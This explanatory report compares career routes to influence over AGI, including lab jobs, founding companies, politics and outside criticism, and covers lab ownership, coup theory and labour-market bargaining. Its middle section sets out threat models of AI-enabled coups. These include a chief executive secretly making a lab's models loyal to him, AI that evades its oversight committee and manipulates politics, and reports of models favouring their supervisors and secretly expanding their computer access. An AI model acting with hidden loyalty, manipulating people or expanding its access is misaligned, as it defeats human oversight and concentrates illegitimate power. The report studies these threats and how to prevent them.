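# Seeking power over AGI from inside the labs, compared with other routes to influence

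## What counts as influence over AGI, and the routes to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs, and several are openly trying to build AGI. Whoever directs AGI might gain a great deal of wealth and political power, so some ambitious people want a say in how the labs build it and who controls it afterwards. Working at a lab seems the most direct route, but people have also tried founding a rival company, entering politics, funding other people's campaigns, and criticising the labs from a university or a charity.

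The term AGI has no settled definition. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes OpenAI's definition, "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This is stricter than requiring a system only to match people. The looser standard is more useful for comparing careers, because most of the disputed decisions come up before anyone can tell whether a system has met either standard.

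### Influence, leverage and formal control

Influence means the ability to change a decision about how people build, release or govern AI from what it would otherwise have been. An employee who argues for delaying a model in the meeting where the lab decides to do so has had no influence if the lab would have done so anyway.

This is hard to judge in practice. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. A company spokesperson instead credited what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the labs told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash. All of these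 explanations could be partly true, and we can't determine how much the researchers mattered because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

The researchers had leverage, which is influence without formal authority that comes from holding something others need or fear to lose. The best machine-learning scientists are so scarce that a few have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a lab that drives them away may fall behind. A donor's money or a critic's ability to hold public attention can also provide leverage.

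Formal control is the legal right to decide, held through office, board votes, shares or public law. Influence and formal control can favor opposite sides. On 1 October 2026, while its researchers were at their most outspoken, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not the firings were justified, the company still held the right to dismiss staff.

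Power-seeking means acting to increase one's own influence, whether for its own sake or for a cause. The term is neutral here. It covers raising a large fund, taking a post in a ministry and filling a team with like-minded colleagues, all of which people do for good and bad reasons. A rough test of someone's motive is whether they would be satisfied if the decision came out right without them. A person who wants to run a lab, and would be fairly content to run it in any direction, would fail this test, while a person who wants stricter testing of new models would be just as glad if a stranger secured it.

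People who want power to advance a cause are hard to tell apart from people who want it for its own sake, since both spend their early years collecting money, allies and titles. They may not be sure themselves which they are. The difference still affects which route suits them, because a senior title that changes no decisions is worth nothing to someone with a cause but is part of the reward for someone who wants power for its own sake.

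### The decisions, and who takes them

People who hope to influence AGI mostly want to affect decisions about what to train, when to release it, what safeguards to require, who gets access, and what to put into law.

The first four mostly belong to company management. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a corporation's board ordinarily selects and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, who hire and manage everyone else. Deciding what to train largely means dividing computing power and staff among projects, so it falls to the chief executive and the heads of research. At Google and Meta, which own their AI units outright, the parent company's management also decides how much computing power and staff those units get.

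The chief executive normally makes the final decision on a release, but at OpenAI the Safety and Security Committee can overrule it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes terms from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, that let the committee require extra precautions or stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Otherwise, safeguards come from each lab's own policies and the law.

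Access is initially a commercial decision by the lab, which chooses its customers, its terms and how widely to offer a new model. Governments can contest those choices as buyers. In 2026 Anthropic had to negotiate with the Pentagon after a clash with senior officials, and Curi reports that Anthropic's own researchers complicated the talks.

Legislatures decide what the law requires, along with the governors or presidents who sign their bills and the agencies and courts that apply them. In the United States, much of this happens at the state level. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California. State officials can also influence a company's internal decisions. Jennings obtained the commitment on OpenAI's safety committee while her office and California's were reviewing the company's plan to restructure, and no OpenAI employee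 had the legal standing to demand that commitment.

### Who controls the five labs

A lab's board can replace its chief executive, so formal control of the lab depends on who can choose or remove the board. The table shows who held that power in late 2026.

| Lab | Who runs it | Who chooses the board | Largest holders | Special body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | Microsoft, about 27% of shares, and the Foundation, 26% (October 2025) | The Foundation, a nonprofit, with its safety committee |
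| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; stockholders elect the rest | Seven co-founders, 50.1% of general votes through one share | The Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, under Alphabet's chief executive | Alphabet's shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together a majority of votes | None with power over the board |
| Meta's AI unit | Alexandr Wang, under Mark Zuckerberg | Meta's shareholders | Zuckerberg, a majority of votes | None with power over the board |
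| SpaceX's AI unit (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk | Musk, through his shares | Musk, about 82% of votes | None with power over the board |

Musk's position is the simplest. SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for that sale, lists Musk as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Each Class B share carries ten votes, compared with one for an ordinary Class A share. Class B holders elect a majority of the board, so Musk can choose that majority for as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. xAI has since become SpaceXAI, and *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports Musk's announcement that it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence".

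The founders of Google and Meta hold a majority of the votes in their companies through shares that carry extra votes. The table omits their percentages because these change from year to year as the founders sell or give away stock, and only the majority matters here. In both companies, the person who runs the AI work is an employee whom the parent company can replace.

Anthropic's arrangement has more parts. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record offering. Two single shares matter more for influence over the company than the 980 million on sale. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the Trust the general authority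 to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Trust has already used this authority, and when Vas Narasimhan, a drug-company executive, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now formed a majority.

The other share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else stockholders decide, including the remaining board seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders, and that if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, the share disappears. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and the seven together own around a tenth of Anthropic. Their voting power is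 therefore about five times their economic stake, and they would keep it even if they gave most of that stake away.

On paper the Trust has more power than the founders, because its directors could outvote the others and dismiss Amodei. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, doubts that it does in practice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of share that votes on only a few matters. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its membership partly supports this view, since none of the four trustees Lichtenberg names made a career in AI. They are the head of a health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman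 of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat is empty.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is still controlled by one, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. Microsoft appoints none of them, although it held slightly more shares than the Foundation when the present structure took effect in October 2025. Like Anthropic, OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated mission alongside profit. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must disregard the shareholders' financial interests.

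There are two reasons to doubt how much control the Foundation has. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, reads the terms as giving the nonprofit the sole right to hire directors but only a non-exclusive right to fire them, which is weaker than the "sole power" to appoint and remove that the Delaware announcement describes. The more practical worry is that the Foundation's directors would mostly have to use their right to replace the board against themselves. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the board of the business, with one more due to step back within a year. Transformer adds that these directors largely defer to Altman. The ownership may also change soon. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed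 confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 but had not settled the timing.

Ultimate formal control of the five labs rests with 23 people. They are the eight Foundation directors listed on OpenAI's page, Anthropic's four trustees and seven co-founders, and Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk. All of them founded a company or joined a board from outside. Many more people make the daily decisions on their behalf, and most careers in a lab would lead to one of those roles.

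### The routes

There are five broad ways to gain influence over AGI, and people do move between them.

- Researchers inside a lab build, test and study the models. They decide technical questions directly and can press their employer on larger ones, with their scarcity as leverage.
- Managers and executives allocate staff and computing power, set internal policy and take or advise on release decisions. They hold formal authority for as long as the people above them allow it.
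- Founders and owners hold votes that choose the board, and founders can also write the rules of a company before anyone else has a claim on it. A small shareholder in one of the five labs has a financial interest and almost no say.
- Politicians, officials and political donors work on what the law demands of every lab at once. Officials can also act through purchasing, investigations and the approval of company restructurings.
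- Researchers and critics outside the labs test models, publish findings, advise governments and campaign. They have no formal control, and they depend on somebody with authority taking notice.

### Five tests for comparing them

Serving in a legislature and working on a research team are hard to compare without a common measure, so this report uses the same five tests for every route.

The first factor is the chance of reaching the position, which people tend to overrate. News reports cover the people who became chief executives and senators, but seldom the far larger number who tried and failed. An estimate should start from the success rate among everyone who made a serious attempt.

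The next factor is the position's weight in decisions, meaning how often its holder can change an outcome and how large those outcomes are. Expected influence is the chance of getting the position multiplied by its weight. If one position has a hundred times the weight of another but is a thousand times less likely to be won, the lesser position is the better bet for someone who only wants to change decisions. Someone who wants the position for itself may reasonably choose differently.

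A route to influence that takes fifteen years is of little use if the important decisions are made in the next five, and estimates of when AGI will arrive vary widely. Someone already halfway through a career in law or government needs less time to reach the same position than a new graduate does.

How long the influence lasts varies widely. Musk's control lasts as long as he keeps his Class B shares. A researcher has leverage as long as the lab finds them hard to replace. A statute stays in force until a later legislature repeals it, and it binds even people who never met its sponsor.

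The remaining test is whether a route can change the direction of AI development or only its speed. Direction means what kind of systems the labs build, under what safeguards and under whose control. A talented engineer who makes training more efficient may only bring forward a model the lab would have built anyway, possibly an unwelcome result if they joined out of concern about safety. Refusing to release a model until it has a particular safeguard can change direction. A six-month pause changes only the date unless someone uses the time to build or govern the system differently. This test matters most for people with a cause, who could rise to real authority in a lab, hold it for years, and find that they had mainly helped the lab build the same systems sooner.

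## Theory: what control of a lab could bring, and the resistance it provokes

Running a frontier lab brings money, fame and a say in important decisions, as running any large company does. Some researchers think it could eventually bring far more power, because AI might let a very small group take over a country. If they are right, the top job at the leading lab could be worth more than almost any other position, and people who want power would have good reason to join that lab. The argument draws on political scientists' work on coups, but nobody can test it directly until AI can run an army or a ministry without people.

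### Why rulers need other people

Even dictators depend on soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to run the ministries, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can refuse. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) summarises the political scientist Milan Svolik's argument that rulers both need and fear the forces that protect them.

Whether soldiers cooperate with a coup depends largely on what they expect other soldiers to do. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, explained this in a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so most will side with whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army goes along, and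 a tenth of the troops can bring down a government that most of the others preferred.

The same logic protects mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. Even winning over the army may not be enough. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with how they ran the country.

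Private companies have seldom tried to seize power, apart from a few rich American firms operating in very poor countries. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons for a coup. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons and would have to collude with the army's other suppliers. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles if weapons can operate without soldiers and one or two labs supply the AI for all of them.

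### How AI could remove that need

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the full argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as military research, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots. They estimate that by 2030 a lab could run millions or even billions of copies, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. A leader with that many obedient workers would no longer need to worry about people refusing orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three ways this could lead to a coup.

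One possibility is that institutions openly build AI to be loyal to whoever leads them. This could happen without a plot. For example, a lab might train its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because managers think further ethical limits would slow the work. An army in a hurry might buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority if they conflict. Leaders have legitimate authority, so it is hard to write rules that let an AI respect that authority and still refuse to help abuse it.

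There is some evidence that AI models already favour the people they report to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment, when cuts could help the chief executive earn a bonus. Models that reported to the chief executive cut 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when he was about to miss his target than when he was safe. For models that reported to an outside auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. This difference could be chance (p = 0.065), but a follow-up on four models gave a clearer result, with an increase of 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 when it went to another executive. This is a mild bias in mostly small or older models, and very far from willingness to help with a coup. However, it appeared even though the models were told to be objective.

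Another possibility is hidden loyalty, where an AI appears to serve everyone but secretly works for one person. Forethought considers an executive at a leading lab the most likely person. The effects could spread well beyond the company, because a lab's AI would help build later systems, including those that armies and governments use. In April 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model undetected. It expected this to become easier as AI took over the research, since fewer employees would be in a position to notice.

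The third is exclusive access, where a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. They could use it to plan, persuade and hack without first placing AI systems loyal to them in the army. The authors expect access to narrow both across labs and within them. The number of leading labs could fall as training costs rise, as AI speeds up its own development, or if a government merges the labs into one project. Inside each lab, management may restrict dangerous capabilities to a few people, but a chief executive can demand an exemption.

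These routes reinforce each other. An executive with exclusive access could use the AI's technical skill to create loyalties that nobody else can detect. Lab leaders would have exclusive access by default, whereas a president would have to intervene in the labs to get it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that a state which automates its work becomes dependent on its AI providers. A ruler who replaced soldiers with AI would therefore depend less on soldiers and more on the lab. This is the best theoretical reason for thinking that control of a lab could be worth more than other positions.

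### The chief-executive scenario

In October 2025 Alex Kastner turned this reasoning into a story for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* uses the timeline of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In mid-2027, the chief executive of a fictional lab, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside. He wants a good future for humanity, and he also likes being in control. With the help of an AI that never refuses his requests, he makes the lab's next models secretly loyal to him.

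The government creates an oversight committee soon afterwards, but the AI it oversees already works for him. The government then shuts down the rival American projects and gives their computing power to OpenBrain. The AI improves his public image and quietly undermines his opponents until the president is a figurehead, so he never needs a military coup.

Kastner assumes that labs have learned to give an AI the goals they intend, which researchers call alignment, but that checking an AI's goals remains harder, so nobody discovers the plot. He also assumes that one company in one country has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power and takes the opportunity when it comes. Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, because a lab that can't tell what goals its AI has will struggle to know whether they are the ones it intended. Safety researchers at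 the labs also tend to be more doubtful about alignment than he assumes.

There is little direct evidence for the last assumption, which is about character. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers hidden loyalties in AI, rates insider threats as moderately likely and cites Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as warnings about unaccountable power. Those were corporate frauds, which are very different from attempts to take over a state.

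Members of the AI Futures Project put the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI doesn't take over by itself. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely, the overall probability would be half that, between 1% and 10%. The members give a higher probability that either a chief executive or a small group will seize power than that a chief executive will do so alone.

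In the AXRP interview, Davidson guessed that there was a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, whether by a president, a lab or anyone else, but called the number "very made up". He sketched the reasoning as two uncertain steps of about 40% each, which multiply to 16%. Kastner's guesses and Davidson's aren't independent, since Kastner drew heavily on Forethought's work and discussed the scenario with all three of its authors.

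The scenario also depends on how much political skill can achieve. A commenter on a repost of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* guessed that manipulation too subtle to be noticed would improve the chief executive's odds at most tenfold, which would turn a one-in-a-thousand chance into about one in a hundred. The commenter doubted that TikTok could ever have put a strongly pro-Beijing candidate in power by adjusting what people saw.

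Kastner replied that the chief executive starts with prestige, and that an AI as skilled as the best human politicians could coordinate its influence over a huge number of people. The reader accepted that the plan would probably work if the AI were "wildly superhuman" at politics. Davidson expects strategic planning to come later than skills such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training. If so, labs and governments may have some time with AIs that are very capable researchers before anyone has an AI that can reliably win power struggles.

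### Who would get the reward

Even if all of this is plausible, it gives most people little reason to join a lab for power. An ordinary dictator shares the spoils with supporters because he would fall without them. A leader with a loyal AI workforce would have no such reason to share. Forethought points out that he could replace even his closest allies after the coup. The rewards he had promised employees, and the value of their shares, would therefore depend on his goodwill.

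Researchers would probably lose their influence before the coup. Labs now need researchers, who need access to the best models to do their work. Once AI can do that work, a lab can replace them and leave only its senior leaders with full access. Researchers would then lose their bargaining power at about the time that control of the lab became most valuable.

An employee could still hope to become chief executive first. If the highest estimate, 20%, is right and the five labs share the risk equally, each chief executive would have a 4% chance of becoming dictator. An employee with a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming chief executive in time would then have a one-in-25,000 chance of becoming dictator, before allowing for AI takeover. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only illustrative, but at each of the five labs a founder still runs either the lab or the company that owns it, and may never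 give up the job.

A few employees matter more than this suggests, because a plot might need their help. Kastner mentions the heads of security and alignment, and Davidson thinks the staff who shape a model's behaviour in the last stages of training would be best placed to give it a hidden loyalty. In Kastner's story, though, the employees who give the chief executive the access he needs believe they are helping with a security investigation and gain nothing from it.

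Such employees can still expose the plan or refuse to take part in it. This is of some use for preventing a takeover, but very little for sharing in one. Davidson encourages lab employees to decide in advance what would make them speak out, and to insist on evidence that nobody could secretly change a model's loyalties. He is wary of employees secretly altering a model themselves, even to prevent a coup, because this is so similar to what they would be trying to stop.

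### What could stop a takeover

Kastner's scenario would be much harder to carry out if several labs stayed close in ability. Governments have long divided armed force among separate bodies to make coups harder, a practice called counterbalancing. Two labs with similar abilities could do the same for AI by inspecting each other's systems, and an army could let one lab's AI shut down a robot controlled by another's. Davidson thinks two separate labs would provide much of the available protection. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cautions that dividing power this way helps only if no single coalition can block every means of recovery.

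There are five labs today, so the theory depends on one of them getting far ahead of the others. That could happen if a small lead in automated research quickly became a large one. An ambitious person would also have to choose the winning lab years in advance.

The state is a more serious obstacle. The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently worried government could stop executives from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing the wrong goals. Kastner gives the example of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb but lost his security clearance after he was no longer needed and had begun to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons.

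A head of state may also have an easier path to a coup than a lab leader. A president can argue in public that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. A lab leader would have to hide the AI's loyalty from employees, outside testers and the army's own security staff, and a test invented five years later could still expose it. Davidson adds that an automated army would probably run on hundreds of different systems, and a lab might not be able to make them all obey it. He sees arguments on both sides and doesn't settle which kind of coup is more likely. For someone seeking this much power, high political office looks at least as promising as running a lab.

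An AI might not obey the person who thinks he controls it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) reports that models in research settings have pursued goals their organisations did not intend and have secretly expanded their access to computer systems. Kastner notes that a loyal AI and one exploiting the chief executive would look almost identical from the outside, so the executive would need enormous confidence in goals he can't inspect.

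Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argued that the risk of helping an AI take over should deter lab leaders from attempting a coup, since they already have comfortable lives and even a 5% chance of that outcome would make it a bad bet. Davidson was not convinced, because a lab might have much better tests than outsiders do and might already have accepted the risk when it decided to release the model. He conceded that a plotter would have to spread the AI faster and further than a cautious company would. The risk therefore works best as a deterrent for leaders who already take it seriously, and they may be the least likely to attempt a coup.

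Forethought also proposes that labs and governments adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and enforce them with independent audits and with security that applies even to senior executives. They would share information and access among employees, boards, auditors and legislators, so that no small group had far better AI than everyone else. Some such rules already exist. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily models help users shift power, notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping with illegitimate concentrations of power and that OpenAI's prohibit eroding civic participation.

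Such rules achieve little if a chief executive, like Kastner's, can use a version of the AI that ignores them. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of the protections, but gives reasons to expect them to help anyway. A government can't change the terms of its contract with a lab on its own, and it's hard to justify removing a safeguard that has few drawbacks. Many leaders might also seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. This last reason is persuasive, because even weak safeguards could stop someone who is tempted but has no plan.

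### Why gathering power provokes resistance

Those obstacles mostly affect people who are already close to controlling very powerful AI. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) argued that resistance starts much earlier and that good motives do little to prevent it. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time but was writing in a personal capacity, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its reasons. His examples include raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, favouring like-minded people for jobs and grants, and keeping research or models secret.

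Outsiders can't easily check why someone wants power, and they know that people often invent good reasons afterwards. So they tend to judge a proposal by who would gain from it, even when the arguments for it are sound. Ngo thought this suspicion led to attacks on billionaire funding, conspiratorial press coverage of AI safety, and the rise of a movement for faster, open development. Those reactions may also have had other causes, such as commercial interest in open models or honest disagreement about the risks. He doesn't estimate how much of the backlash was about power.

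Some commenters thought the label was too broad. One gave the example of Alice, who goes to networking events because she wants a job in housing policy. Hardly anyone would call that power-seeking or try to stop her. The commenter worried that Ngo was making a bold claim about all attempts to gain influence when he could defend only a modest one, that certain ways of seeking power do more social harm than people realize.

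Ngo compared this to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. Going to one networking event doesn't count as power-seeking, but taking every opportunity to pitch oneself to the most powerful people around clearly does. He said he had never claimed that seeking power was bad overall, only that it usually provokes resistance, and that people who expect to avoid this by being clever are mostly fooling themselves. But he conceded that for individuals the problem is often just a lack of skill, and that movements find it much harder to avoid. His argument therefore gives one ambitious person only a weak reason to avoid a lab, though it gives a group a stronger reason not to fill a lab or a ministry with its members.

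Other readers objected to Ngo's working at OpenAI. One pointed out that OpenAI was seeking enormous power, and that much of what he criticised was an attempt to stop it. Ngo had said that people already expect companies to seek power, and he added a note about his employer after the complaints. The objection is a reason to read him carefully, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about how outsiders react.

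Ngo also expected the contests to get harder as more people realise that AI matters. He thought people who are extremely good at winning power struggles would join in, putting newcomers who are mainly good at research at a disadvantage. He advised people with a cause to inform the public, support limits on concentrated power, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they belong to the right group. One commenter replied that this would not be enough, and that people who share the community's concerns need to hold power themselves. Ngo suspected that people who expect disaster tend to overrate that strategy.

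OpenAI's origins fit his argument. Fear of what another lab's leader might do with AGI helped to create OpenAI, and then caused suspicion among its founders. The AI Futures Project quotes an email, released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, in which the co-founder Ilya Sutskever reminded a fellow founder of their shared fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever also warned that OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let one of its own founders become a dictator.

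## Theory and labour-market figures: when a lab depends on its researchers

For now, the head of a lab needs people who can build the next model, and those people can refuse or leave. This gives some employees more leverage than others. A lab might delay a release to keep one scientist but barely notice when another employee resigns over the same issue. Between 1962 and 1981, social scientists worked out most of the theory that explains this difference. Their arguments transfer fairly easily to AI labs, and recent figures on hiring and pay give a rough idea of how much leverage different employees have.

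### Power as the other side's dependence

People often speak of power as a personal trait, like height. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that it belongs to a relationship instead, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another. His theory starts from an equation:

A's power over B = B's dependence on A

A's power over B here means the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B depends more on A when B strongly wants something A can provide, and less when B can easily get it elsewhere.

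A lab therefore depends more on a researcher the more it wants the work and the fewer other people could do it. Emerson thought scarcity was decisive in how groups value their members. He asked whether a baseball team prizes its pitcher above its centre fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find. By the same reasoning, the staff who keep a lab's computers running could be essential as a group but have little leverage individually, because the lab could replace any one of them.

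Researchers also depend on the lab, for salary, computing power and the company of its other researchers. Each side's power in a dispute depends on the difference between the two levels of dependence. Emerson imagined a group that depends on its most valued member at a level of 5, while that member depends on the group at a level of only 1 because other groups would gladly take them. The group is at a disadvantage of 4, and this member will probably be among the first to leave.

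The weaker side can restore the balance by wanting less, finding another source of what it wants, making the stronger side care more about the relationship, or joining forces with others. A lab that depends too much on one scientist could drop the project, train other people to do the work, or offer a title and money that the scientist would hate to lose. In Emerson's example, such rewards raise the top member's dependence from 1 to 5, which removes the group's disadvantage. A promotion can therefore reduce someone's leverage over the lab while increasing their formal authority. When employees are the weaker side, they can form a coalition, as workers did when they organised unions.

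The theory also explains why formal authority has limits. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the demand, but if the dean ordered the professor to polish the dean's car, they would side with the professor. Similarly, a chief executive's right to dismiss an employee is probably most secure when colleagues think the employee was in the wrong.

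Emerson reported two experiments whose results fit the theory. People conformed more when they cared more about the group, and less when other groups accepted them. In groups with a changing membership, conformity was high among both the highest-ranking and the lowest-ranking members. This is only weak evidence about labs, because conforming in an experiment is very different from accepting an employer's decision about a dangerous product. But it suggests that researchers with other offers will speak more freely, and that people who have recently risen to the top may be more compliant than one would expect from their market value.

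### Leaving and objecting

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes what people do when an organisation disappoints them. His later encyclopedia entry, *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008), defines exit as withdrawing from the relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. At a lab, exit means resigning, while voice covers everything from an argument in a meeting to an open letter.

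Arguing internally and leaving can help or hinder each other. Managers find it harder to ignore a complaint from someone who might leave. Once that person has left, though, nobody inside is making the complaint. If the people who object most also have the best outside offers, a wave of resignations will leave behind a more compliant staff. This especially hurts the leavers' cause if managers took more notice of internal arguments than of departures.

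Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* turns these ideas into a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. Leaving causes losses, and the leaders can prevent it by choosing a policy that the members like better. Voice, which means taking part in setting policy, also burdens members, but it gives them a share of what the two sides gain by avoiding the departure. Both sides may therefore prefer a compromise to a resignation.

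The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Dowding et al. (2000), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, reviewed how other scholars had used it and found the results "somewhat disappointing". They thought the scheme was more complicated than it looks, and that scholars must separate different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty to test it. At a lab, for example, a scientist who quietly moves to a rival and one who resigns with a public warning have both chosen exit, but the second has also used voice, and the effects on the lab could be quite different.

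### When a lab should yield

Suppose an employee asks a lab to delay a release. If the lab agrees, it bears a cost *Y*, mostly from lost sales and ground lost to rivals. If it refuses and the employee leaves, it bears a cost *L*, which includes finding a replacement, delays to the employee's projects, and the loss of any colleagues who follow. If *p* is the chance that refusing drives the employee out, the expected cost of refusing is *p* × *L*. A lab that cares only about costs should yield when

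*p* × *L* > *Y*

*p* should include only departures that the lab could prevent by yielding. If someone has a 20% chance of leaving after a refusal and a 5% chance of leaving even if the lab yields, their *p* is 15%.

The table applies this to two employees who make the same request. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Scarce senior researcher | Replaceable engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the lab if they leave (*L*) | $300 million | $1 million |
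| Chance of leaving if the lab refuses | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of leaving if the lab yields | 5% | 5% |
| Expected cost of refusing (*p* × *L*) | $45 million | $50,000 |
| Cost of yielding (*Y*) | $40 million | $40 million |
| Cheaper choice | Yield | Refuse |

The researcher would only narrowly get the delay. If it cost $50 million, the lab should refuse. An engineer acting alone would fail, because even a certain resignation would cost the lab only $1 million. Engineers could succeed by acting together, but it would take about 800 of them, each with the same odds of leaving, to match the cost of the delay. Fewer might be enough in practice, because a lab would struggle to replace hundreds of people at once. Most employees therefore have realistic leverage only as part of a coalition.

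The cost of yielding has probably risen a great deal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, or from about $6 million a day to $90 million a day. The senior researcher's $45 million equalled a week of the company's revenue in early 2025, and half a day's a year later. Delaying one model wouldn't stop all sales, and a scientist whose work improves the models has also become more valuable as the models earn more. But employees whose value hasn't kept up with sales can now win only much smaller concessions relative to the size of the business.

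The calculation leaves out some of the lab's other options. If an extra $20 million in pay would persuade the researcher to stay, the lab would save money by paying it and refusing the delay. Extra pay works better on someone who wants money or status than on someone who cares only about the release. The lab could also start training a replacement and refuse next time. If managers expect one concession to encourage ten more requests, they should add the cost of those requests to *Y*.

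Managers also have to guess at *p*. An employee may exaggerate their willingness to resign, but can't do so often, since everyone will notice if they stay after losing. Some managers might agree with the request on its merits. They may then think the delay does the lab little harm or even helps it, and the employee can succeed by persuasion without any threat. Curi reports an OpenAI investor's view that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers, which is the yielding condition in practice, at least for those researchers.

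### Promotion as a tournament

An ambitious employee could try to become one of a lab's leaders instead of putting pressure on them. The standard economic theory of this kind of competition comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. They noticed that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, though his skills can't have tripled overnight. They explained the president's pay as a prize that makes people who hope to win it work harder while they are in junior jobs.

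In the simplest version, two equally able workers compete. Each worker's output is the sum of an investment in skill, which the worker chooses, and luck. Whoever produces more gets the larger prize, *W*₁, and the other gets *W*₂, however narrow the margin. Each worker keeps investing until the cost of a little more skill equals what it adds to their expected prize:

marginal cost of skill = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0)

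The term *g*(0) is how much a little more skill raises the chance of winning when the two workers are evenly matched. The gap between the prizes therefore determines how hard people try, while the general level of the prizes determines whether they enter. Since both workers reason alike, they invest equally and each wins half the time. With more contestants of equal ability, each one's chance falls in proportion.

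Lazear and Rosen found that such contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part, and that the best gap between prizes widens as luck matters more. A company can therefore offer enormous rewards at the top even when the odds of getting there are poor and unpredictable. The company can still benefit, because the people who lose also work hard for years.

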